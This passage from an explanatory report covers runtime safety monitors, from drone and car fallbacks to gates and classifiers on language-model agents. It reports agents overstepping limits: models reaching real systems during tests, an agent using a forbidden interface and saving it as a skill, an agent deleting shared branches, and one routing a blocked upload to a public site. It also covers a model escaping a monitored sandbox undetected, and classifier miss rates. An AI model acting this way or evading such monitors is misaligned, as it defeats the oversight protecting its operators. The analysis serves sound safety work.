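Suppose the switch acts at 0.30 and the capable controller should keep control while the true value is at most 0.20. D can then be no more than 0.10. In Al-Eryani's network γ was 0.913, so noise of 0.03 gave a D of 0.066, which is within that limit. Noise of 0.1 gave a D of 0.219, so the monitor might hand control to the fallback when nothing was wrong. If γ is zero, D is unbounded and the fallback may never give up control. Safety holds in all these cases if the attacker corrupts no more channels than the designer assumed, so for this monitor the 2q condition determines only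 how much the capable controller can do.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a real drone in *Secure Safety Filter*. The drone had to stay inside a square that extended 3 metres from the centre in each direction, while its controller flew it around a loop with corners 2.8 metres out. The drone's computer received two copies of its position and velocity, and the researchers corrupted one position reading. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square when they fixed that reading at 2.5 metres, scaled it to a quarter of its value or shifted it by 1.5 metres, but not when they added random noise.

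The new filter finds every position the drone might be in and makes the smallest change to the command that is safe for all of them. It brought the drone back into the square and kept it there. With the shifted reading, the drone stayed farther from one edge than necessary, because the filter had to allow for the false position as well as the true one.

The second copy in this test was identical to the first, so the experiment supports the filter's logic but doesn't show how well two real sensors would work together. The proof also requires at least one command that is safe for every possible position. When no such command existed, the researchers had the drone hover, which a fixed-wing aircraft could not do.

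### Pushing the system to the threshold

An attacker can force a handover without falsifying anything. Someone who steps in front of a car, for example, makes it brake while all its sensors are reading correctly. Al-Eryani uses the term "truthful adversary" for a person who creates real conditions for the sensors to detect. Such a person controls the switch in practice, because a monitor that didn't respond to those conditions would also fail to respond to real danger.

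The fallback may still keep the system safe if it is strong enough. Al-Eryani tested this in a simulated phone network in which the attacker's devices made real connections in one cell. The network stayed within its limits with up to two extra connections per period, but not with five. At five, the monitor measured the load correctly and handed over control when it should, but the fallback couldn't shed load fast enough. An engineer can address this by giving the fallback more capacity.

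In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco showed how easy it can be to force a handover. The group Safe Street Rebel, which opposed the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's driverless taxi services, put traffic cones on the cars' bonnets, as KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes. A car would switch on its flashing lights and stay where it was until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times in a few months.

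Neither company told the reporters why a cone disables a car. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist who has studied other driverless software, said programmers make such software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious, and the software may then fail to drive normally when it is safe to do so. The cars' sensors probably detected correctly that something was on the bonnet. Stopping is also defensible, since a cone could block a sensor or fall into traffic.

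The protest probably had little effect on the service as a whole. Cruise said so in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023), and although the company had an interest in saying it, dozens of stops over several months is few for two fleets with hundreds of cars. But a needless stop can harm other people more than the car's owner. The city's fire department logged 66 incidents with driverless cars between May 2022 and July 2023, and its chief said that some had blocked fire engines, though these incidents didn't depend on cones.

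### A capable controller in the attacker's hands

An attacker can also force the fallback to act by taking over the capable controller. Simplex is designed to stay safe whatever that controller does, but on many machines both controllers run on one computer, and an intruder could disable the fallback and the switch as well. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, protected such a machine by restarting its computer repeatedly. The method relies on inertia, because even an intruder with full control needs time to crash a physical machine. Each cycle has four steps:

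1. The computer restarts and loads clean software from read-only memory, with its network and debugging connections off.
2. The fallback controls the machine while the computer calculates how long an intruder could have full control without putting it beyond recovery. The calculation includes the time for the next restart.
3. The computer sends this time to a separate hardware timer, which accepts only one setting per restart.
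4. The connections come back on and the capable controller takes over until the timer forces another restart.

If the machine is too close to danger for any safe interval, the fallback stays in charge until there is enough room.

The researchers tested this on a laboratory helicopter, a model with two fans that must not hit the surface below. In the worst attack they tried, a malicious program turned off the fans the moment the connections came on. The helicopter never hit the surface, but it made no progress along its path because it spent nearly all its time restarting or recovering under the fallback.

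The restarts take up time even without an attack, so this defence suits a slow-changing system like a warehouse much better than an aircraft. An intruder could crash the helicopter so quickly that the longest safe interval was 1.23 seconds, while a restart took 0.39 seconds. The researchers calculated that the capable controller would be available 64.3% of the time. For a simulated warehouse, where heaters and coolers change the temperature slowly, the longest safe interval was about an hour and 44 minutes, and availability was 99.9%.

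The guarantee assumes that the sensors and motors are genuine. A restart removes an intruder from the computer, but it can't correct falsified sensor readings, so it doesn't replace the defences described earlier.

### What the defences give up

Hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for handing over and handing back, stops an attacker from making control flip back and forth with tiny changes, but it makes each forced handover last longer. Suppose the fallback takes over when the gap to the car ahead is below 40 metres, the true gap is 45, and an attacker causes one false reading of 39. With a single threshold, the network regains control a tenth of a second later. If it must wait until the gap reaches 50 metres, and the gap is opening at 2 metres per second, the same false reading keeps the fallback in control for 2.5 seconds.

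A monitor can also ignore objects that appear only briefly. Ganiuly and colleagues required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the emergency brake could act, which prevented 63.7% of needless emergency stops. This rule also delays braking for real obstacles. At ten frames a second, waiting for the third frame takes 0.2 seconds, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time. A real obstacle that keeps dropping out of view may never appear in three consecutive frames.

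Slowing down whenever the detections became unstable reduced the opposite error, collisions with vanishing cars, from 27.3% to 9.4% of highway runs, but journeys took 6.8% longer. Combining this safeguard with the three-frame rule and a limit on sudden changes in braking reduced total collisions by 68.9% and needless emergency stops by 54.1%. The three-frame rule alone prevented a larger share of needless stops.

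Diverse sensors, such as a camera and a radar, are a stronger defence if one trick can't deceive them all. Extra sensors add cost and weight, and they help only if the monitor combines them well. If it brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, each new sensor gives an attacker another way to force a stop. If it brakes only when a majority detect one, an attacker has to deceive more sensors, but a genuine warning from a single sensor no longer stops the car. A sensor that the attacker can't influence avoids this tradeoff, so it is worth identifying such sensors before buying more of the others.

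Designers might also keep the threshold secret or vary it at random. A random threshold must never be later than the last safe moment, so in the braking example it could lie anywhere between 38.7 and 58.7 metres. An attacker who wants to be certain of suppressing a handover would have to add at least 20 metres to the distance reading, whereas adding one metre can cause a crash if the threshold is fixed at 38.7 metres. But the random threshold makes the car brake 10 metres earlier on average, and an attacker who wants to force a handover can usually do so with a smaller change to the reading. The switch also has to draw the threshold only once per approach, because if it drew a new one every cycle, one would soon fall near 58.7 metres.

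A fixed threshold of 48.7 metres would have the same average penalty and always tolerate an error of 10 metres. Randomness is therefore most useful against attackers who can't risk a failed attempt. The threshold stays secret only until somebody has watched enough handovers to estimate it.

The evidence for keeping the system model secret is better. Al-Eryani's attack has to cancel its own traces exactly. When the attacker's model was off by 1%, the traces were detectable in 92% of trials, and at 0.5%, in 76%. This protection is only probabilistic, and a patient attacker may be able to improve the model. Abdi and colleagues used randomness in a similar way, shuffling the order of the computer's tasks after each restart so that an intruder couldn't simply repeat the previous attack.

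The most dangerous defence is a limit on how often the fallback may take over. If the switch allows three handovers an hour, an attacker can use them up with false alarms, leaving the car unprotected against a real obstacle. Such a limit is acceptable only where the machine is safe without the fallback, as the 737 MAX is without MCAS. Elsewhere, the designer can limit how often the capable controller regains control. For example, the fallback could stay in charge after three handovers until a person has investigated. This keeps the machine safe, but an attacker then needs only three false alarms to stop it until that person arrives. An agent that keeps retrying after its gate blocks it calls for a similar rule.

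Since no monitor can prevent a truthful adversary from forcing handovers, designers also need to make each handover less disruptive. Attar and Lucia's water tanks can resume their task automatically once back near their resting point. A taxi with a cone on its bonnet has to wait for someone to remove the cone, and may block the street until then.

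## What the pattern requires of language-model agents

The systems described so far all control the motion of something physical, such as a car, an aircraft or the water in a tank, and engineers can write equations for that motion. A language-model agent usually acts through software, where the conditions that make a check on proposed actions effective in a car may be missing.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that looks after a company's database. The backup disk is 95% full, and the agent has to free space. It finds a folder named "active", takes the name to mean backups that are still being written, and decides to delete the contents. But the folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its data. The command has no syntax errors, and the agent's account has permission to run it.

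The language model is the capable controller, and the check on its proposals, often called a gate, is the switch. The fallback is whatever happens when the gate blocks a proposal. Some gates apply fixed rules, and others rely on a person or a second model. In trusted monitoring, for example, a weaker, trusted model scores the actions of a stronger, untrusted one.

The car's switch works because the network proposes one command per cycle, the switch can measure the distance to the obstacle, the network has no other connection to the wheels, the designers know the recoverable set, and braking is safe from any state in that set. Each of these conditions may not hold for the database agent.

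### Repeated proposals

If the switch rejects the network's command, the fallback acts, but a language-model agent usually gets another try. After the gate blocks one deletion, the agent may propose deleting a different folder, and it may continue until the gate allows one of its proposals.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates how retries raise the chance that a gate admits a bad proposal. If the gate admits 5% of bad proposals and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten bad proposals passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 bad proposals, it is about 92%. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to defeat the gate.

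The chance of at least one error depends on how the errors are related. If all 50 proposals are rewordings of one idea and the gate judges them all alike, the chance stays at 5%. If the errors never coincide, it reaches 50% after ten proposals and 100% after twenty. A designer who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which case applies.

One repair is to make the gate stricter. To keep the total chance of admitting a bad proposal at 5% over 50 tries, however the errors are related, the gate can admit only 0.1% of bad proposals, and a gate that strict will usually refuse more good ones. Another repair is to limit the tries. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) gives each course of action a fixed number of retries, after which the system has to involve a person, wait or stop. With three tries and independent errors, the chance of admitting a bad proposal is 14%. Limiting the agent's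 tries is safer than limiting the fallback, because the gate can still refuse every time. But it only works if the software recognises a reworded proposal as another try.

### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy. At each step, the gate uses its own evidence to compute a set of allowed actions. If the agent's proposal is in the set, it runs; otherwise, the fallback takes over. An action is bad if nobody can guarantee that it meets the safety requirements and leaves the fallback able to recover. The designer has to limit α, the probability that the set contains any bad action.

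This works for any agent because a bad proposal can run only if it is in the set, and the set contains a bad action with probability at most α. The bound holds however many times the agent tries, and even if it knows exactly what is in the set. No smaller bound would cover every agent, because an agent that always found a bad action when the set contained one could run it with probability α.

The probability of breaking a safety requirement during a task is at most the sum of the α values for all the steps, plus η, the probability that the safety case for the fallback is wrong. For example, if α is one in 100,000 at each of 1,000 steps and η is one in 1,000, the total is at most 1.1%. The operator can replace the language model, even in the middle of a task, without redoing the safety argument, because a worse model would trigger the fallback more often but wouldn't raise this bound. Wan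 and colleagues show that the original Simplex guarantee is the special case with one proposal per step, a fully visible state and a fixed switching rule.

The agent's own statements may shrink the set of permitted actions but must never enlarge it. If the gate skipped its check whenever the agent reported high confidence, the agent could take any action by reporting high confidence. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to language models that advise chemical plant operators. The model's authority can narrow when evidence becomes unreliable, but it can't expand just because the model claims that a broader action is necessary.

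The theorem assumes that somebody can determine which actions are bad in which states, and Wan and colleagues leave that task to the designer. The car uses a braking formula to do this. The nearest equivalent for the database agent is a list of permitted commands, which included the disastrous deletion. A list without any deletions would have prevented it, but would also have stopped the agent from clearing out files that nobody needs.

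### Telling a safe state from a dangerous one

A gate that allows some deletions has to distinguish restore points from junk. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how well any gate can do this.

Suppose the folder contains either old test files, which the agent may delete, or the company's only restore points. Let α be the largest acceptable probability that the gate admits a bad action when the folder holds restore points. Let β be the probability that it refuses the deletion when the folder holds test files. Finally, let δ measure how far the evidence separates the two cases. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any particular result in the two cases, so it is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both and 1 if the evidence always settles the matter. Then

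α + β + δ ≥ 1

The gate admits the deletion with probability at most α in the dangerous case. Because its decision depends only on the evidence, that probability can be at most δ higher in the harmless case, which limits it to α + δ. With δ = 0.2 and α = 0.01, the limit is 21%, so the gate has to refuse a harmless deletion at least 79% of the time. To admit it 90% of the time without raising α, the gate would need evidence with a δ of at least 0.89.

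A more intelligent monitor can use the evidence better, but it can't exceed this limit. When δ = 0, the result resembles the one for falsified sensors, where no calculation could distinguish two states that produced the same readings.

Software has an advantage here because a gate can often collect more evidence with little effort. It can list the files, read their dates and check whether any restore procedure uses them. Such checks raise δ if their results would differ between the two cases. They help less when the answer isn't recorded anywhere, such as whether a colleague still needs a file or whether a customer will read a message as a promise.

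Safe operation is still possible despite this limit. Wan and colleagues point out that designers can exclude the dangerous case in advance, for example by keeping restore points on a disk that the agent can't change. The gate can also allow only actions that are acceptable in both cases. The agent could copy the folder to another disk, check the copy and then delete the original. This would free the same space and keep the folder's contents, whatever they were. If no such action exists, the fallback takes over.

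### No other route to the outside world

The guarantee for a certified set also requires every action to pass through the gate. If the agent bypasses the gate with probability p, the probability of harm is at least p times the rate at which those actions do harm, and the theorem does not limit that rate.

A car's engineers can trace the connections between the network and the brakes. Listing every way an agent with a command line can act is harder, because one command can start a program that starts others, and each may use stored passwords or the internet. A gate that checks only the first command may have no record of what the later programs do.

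Some routes are open by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, the company found transcripts that the search had missed, and these included a fourth case, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The cases show that a company can be wrong for months about whether its isolation works, though they don't show how often isolation fails.

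The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave agents internet access in one of its own tests. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people, which was not part of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

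An agent that can store its own tools may also store a way around its rules. Zabolotnii cites a report of an agent that discovered an interface outside the rules of its task environment and used it despite an instruction not to. The agent then saved the method as a reusable skill, which later rounds of automatic refinement improved.

He and Yu's remedy is to separate the reasoning from the power to act. Their agent, which has no direct access to the database, submits a structured request that lists the resources to change, the operations to perform and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. A separate gate has the credentials and carries out only approved requests. This is probably the closest software equivalent of putting the car's switch between the network and the wheels, although it depends on the security of the computer that runs the gate.

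An agent may have separate gates for email, files and payments, but the proof by Wan and colleagues covers only a single gate. They note that designers would have to recalculate the risk for several gates on separate channels.

### Deleted files, sent messages and half-finished work

After the agent deletes the restore points, the database still works and nobody has lost any data. Like a car one metre from a wall, the system hasn't broken a safety requirement, so it is still in the safe set. But it has left the recoverable set, because nothing can bring the data back if the main disk fails.

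A deletion can also be harmless if the system keeps deleted files for 30 days and someone notices the mistake in time to restore them. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on what else exists, such as a second copy, and on how much time remains. The 30 days play the same role as the car's braking distance, so an alarm on day 31 comes too late. A review as late as the one that found Anthropic's January incident would have missed that deadline by months.

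A sent message usually has no such period. The sender can apologise, but the recipient has already read it and may have acted on it, so the gate has to approve or block the message before it is sent. Designers can create a recovery period by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes, a delay that matters little for a newsletter but may be too long for an urgent warning.

This difference affects what kind of monitoring is useful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats and distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. Monitoring after the fact can be enough for reversible changes, but irreversible ones need to be blocked before they happen.

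Half-finished work is harder to classify. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old system to a new one, and the gate stops it halfway. The records are now split between the two systems, which may be worse than having them all in either one. Within a single system, a database transaction prevents this by taking effect completely or not at all. But an agent that books a flight through one company and a hotel through another has no transaction covering both bookings. If the hotel is full, someone has to cancel the flight and may lose the fare.

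So the gate can't always evaluate actions one at a time. Before it admits the first step, it should check that every later point where it might stop the agent has a way back or a safe way to finish. The car's switch does this by checking the whole braking path before it lets the network drive for another cycle. Software makes part of this easier, because an operator can take a snapshot or try the change on a copy first.

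A trial run also has to last long enough to reveal delayed harm. ADMITBench simulates what a proposed action would do to a chemical reactor or a distillation column. The plant's profile fixes how much time the simulation must cover, so the language model can't choose a shorter period that leaves out the bad result. But these simulations rely on equations for the plant, and no comparable equations exist for how a customer or a newspaper would react to an email.

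### Refusing, stopping, undoing and asking

Refusing is often safe in software, because most office work can wait. If the gate blocks a report, the report is late. This is an advantage over driving, where a car at speed can't just do nothing. But refusing isn't safe when a situation gets worse by itself. If the backup disk keeps filling and the gate refuses every proposal, the next backup will fail and the company will be left without protection.

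Stopping the agent altogether works well when it has only been reading. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked agents to calculate an average profit from a file. One agent found the answer in its first few turns, then repeated the same calculation until it reached the turn limit. Ending that run loses nothing, but ending the transfer of customer records halfway might lose a great deal, so the fallback for that task needs a procedure for finishing or reversing the transfer.

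Undoing an action has the best result when it works, but it can also do damage. If an operator restores an hour-old snapshot to reverse one bad deletion, everyone else who used the system loses an hour of work. A company also can't know that its restore procedure works if it has never tested it. An undo procedure deserves the trust given to a Simplex fallback only if engineers have tested it from the states in which it would have to start.

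Asking a person can bring in information that neither the agent nor the gate has. The database administrator may know exactly what "active" means. But the system normally holds the action until the answer arrives, so asking is only as safe as waiting.

Reviewers also have limited time. If agents send 60 requests an hour and each takes three minutes to check properly, one person can check 20 an hour and the queue grows by 40. He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. Zabolotnii therefore allows the system to rely on human review only while a qualified person can finish it before the deadline. If the deadline passes, the system waits or stops and never treats silence as approval. An approval also lapses if the proposed action or the evidence behind it changes before the action runs.

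These four responses suit different situations, so a software agent may need several fallbacks. In Zabolotnii's scheme, the kind of check that failed determines which one applies. If an agent prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines, the scheme calls for a retry with a fresh list. The order then goes to a clinician, and if none is available in time, the system holds it. Misra and colleagues also count "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor or the model lacks the authority to act. An evaluation that rewarded only completed tasks would discourage these responses.

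### Proposals for agents, and the case against a single gate

Several groups have proposed using Simplex for agents. Yu and colleagues suggest a supervision layer that compares an agent's stated intentions with its actions, tracks repeated calls and can force the agent to stop. In one of their tests, an agent said it would not delete a patient's record, then read the database and tried to run code to delete the record. When the researchers replayed recorded failures through the layer, it caught the violations and didn't block harmless runs.

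That is weak evidence, because the study used only four tasks and older models such as GPT-4o, and the layer never supervised a live agent. Yu and colleagues call the transfer from Simplex "non-trivial" and consider how to do it an open question.

The most literal use of the pattern comes from MSBAI, a company that automates engineering work. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. The company reports that a small specialised model working under such software predicted collision risks between objects in orbit more accurately than fine-tuned language models did.

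GURU lets language models translate people's instructions and help people review evidence, but not make consequential decisions. In a similar plan by Zheng and colleagues for cars, drones and robots, large models assist but don't control the machine directly. Both proposals support the pattern in settings where physics provides a trusted reference. They offer little for an agent that writes emails, because no validated software can determine whether an email is safe to send.

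*Position* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In its example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms and bring water where needed. A check before the robot sets out can confirm that the plan respects rest periods. Only a check of present conditions can reveal that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and only a check during the movement can limit the force of the robot's arm as it hands over a glass.

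This is a good argument against checking a plan once and then letting it run. It is less clearly an argument against the kind of gate Wan and colleagues describe, which computes a new set before every action and can use whatever is known by then. Bensalem and colleagues reply that a single component that does all this still contains the three stages. The remaining disagreement is about auditing. With three separate layers, an inspector can see which one failed, whereas Wan and colleagues need only one number for the whole gate.

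The two papers disagree more deeply about what happens when the operator changes the model. Wan and colleagues say the guarantee stays the same. Bensalem and colleagues say that someone has to estimate all the probabilities again, because a new model will produce different plans. Both can be right, because they start from different kinds of evidence. A new model makes no difference if the gate's error rate holds for every possible agent, as it would for a correct calculation of which folders the agent can change. But if engineers measured the error rate by watching one model's proposals, it applies only to that model. Error rates for gates that rely on a language model's judgement nearly always come from this kind of measurement.

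Bensalem and colleagues accept that their assurance is only statistical. If each of three layers works 99% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time, whether or not the layers' failures are correlated. The 99% figures are hard to establish, because standard methods assume independent samples and each step of an agent's work depends on the previous ones.

When one language model runs several checks, the checks tend to fail together. This does no harm if they look for different problems and the system needs them all. If two such checks each fail 1% of the time, at least one fails about 2% of the time when the failures are independent, but only 1% of the time when they always coincide. If the checks are backups for the same problem, shared failures remove most of the benefit, as in the example of Mobileye's three components.

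He and Yu send each request to a panel of models from different families. The models can read but not change anything. Some have a veto, and the required level of agreement rises with the severity of the possible consequences. In their own tests on 500 invented scenarios, a single checking model approved 18.5% of unsafe requests and the panel approved 0.3%, with a typical delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. That delay would be far too long for a car but is acceptable for most database work.

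The improvement is large, but the safety figures leave out ambiguous scenarios, in which the evidence doesn't clearly separate a safe request from a dangerous one. The α + β + δ bound implies that any gate has to perform badly in those scenarios. Retries also matter, because even if the panel's errors were independent, an agent that made 50 unsafe requests would get at least one through 14% of the time.

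Zabolotnii tested for a different weakness, the failure to catch hazards that the designers didn't think of. The gate in this study was a set of checks on a coding agent's changes to files, and an action could run only if it passed every one. A model from another company wrote 124 new test cases without seeing the checks. Of the 79 that contained a planted fault, the gate admitted 35, because none of its checks covered those faults. Requiring an action to pass every check doesn't help when the check it would fail is missing. The car's safety proof doesn't cover unforeseen hazards either, but an agent with a command line can do harm in many more ways than a car can.

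### How reliable the monitors are

The gate's danger estimate often comes from another language model, which reads the agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, based on its actions, outputs and other evidence. It adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

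AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps, up from a previous best of about six minutes. When a model can do more of its work without writing it down, a monitor can detect less by reading its reasoning.

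AISI also tested whether models could leave a simulated closed environment without setting off a monitor with access only to their actions. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to leave the most weakly protected version, it succeeded without an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% figure covers only the runs in which the model tried to escape. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. For a gate, though, the 45% figure matters more, because a gate has to work when the agent does propose something harmful.

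A monitor's error rate in tests may also differ from its error rate in real use, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. AISI found that the same model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This possible difference is a practical reason to prefer guarantees that hold for every agent, where designers can get them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think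 its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. If they are right about why the risk was low, that reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve, unless the monitors improve too.

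Operators can also reduce how much depends on the monitor. A second copy of the restore points, on a disk the database agent can't change, would survive even if every monitor approved the deletion.

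## Two handover rules in use for language models

Anthropic applies two handover rules to its own models. One is *auto mode* in Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. A classifier, here a language model with instructions for recognising dangerous actions, checks each action the agent proposes. The other rule applies to Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. When classifiers flag a user's request, a weaker model answers it instead.

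### Auto mode

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve every command and every file change, so the user decided whether each action went ahead. Users who tired of this could turn off all the prompts or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that needs new settings for each new capability. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a middle option in March 2026.

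Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user would have approved.

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without consulting the classifier. Reading and searching change nothing, and the user can review the edits through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. This division roughly follows which actions the user can recover from. Auto mode also suspends any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because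 commands run under that permission would otherwise bypass the classifier.

### What the classifier receives and blocks

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. For the same reason, Wan and colleagues require that an agent's statements never enlarge the set of permitted actions. Anthropic also removed the results because they can include web pages and files in which an attacker has planted instructions. A separate probe scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to hijack the agent.

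The missing results are sometimes useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to delete a job with a particular number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. But when Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When the classifier received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since added a few facts to the classifier's input, such as whether code will go to a public or a private destination.

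More than twenty default rules describe what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. The classifier has to judge a command by its effect, so when the agent runs a script it wrote, the classifier has to consider the script's contents.

For most of these rules, the decision depends on what the user authorised. Anthropic explains in its documentation that a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. A few hard rules, such as the built-in one against sending data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says. To get past one, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

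### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. The agent therefore keeps control of the task. In one case at Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

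After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running with no way to ask anyone, it stops. The first fallback is therefore to refuse the action, and the second is to ask a person. The user can also open a list of blocked actions at any time and mark one for another try.

### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons about the actions that the first one flagged, and can release them. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions:

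| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut needless blocks by a factor of about twenty, but it also released some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

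The 17% figure matters most because it comes from real mistakes, but 17% of 52 is only about nine actions. With so few, the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% for the first stage would be 3.4 actions, so these percentages may be averages over repeated runs. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

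In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but no version gained more than it lost.

Harmless work should rarely trigger the return to manual approval, because at a 0.4% rate of needless blocks, a session would take about 5,000 tool calls to reach twenty blocks through false alarms alone. The limits on blocked actions offer less protection against a persistent agent. If the classifier's errors were independent, an agent that made three dangerous proposals would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through, by the retry calculation in the previous section. The chance would be lower if the classifier judged similar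 proposals alike.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

### How carefully people approve

Such careful reviewers may be rare. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe. Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence because it used commands that the reviewer should have refused.

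Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved, and allowed 6 that testers refused.

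The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but it may overstate how careless people are with their own work, because the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since auto mode lets customers run its agents for longer. The study supports the company's claim that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It doesn't show that auto mode is safer than an expert who reads every command before a change to a live database. Anthropic still advises people to review such changes themselves.

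Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the study, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

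On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that the mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans.

Returning to manual approval gives the decision to the kind of reviewer who missed 86% of the dangerous commands in the study. That reviewer may do better here, because prompts that appear only after repeated blocks are rare, and the testers were most careful when they had seen few prompts. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, so they don't accept everything automatically. But the study did not test prompts that follow a series of blocks.

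### Tests by outsiders, and OpenAI's Codex

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a separate set it had withheld from Anthropic. On the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

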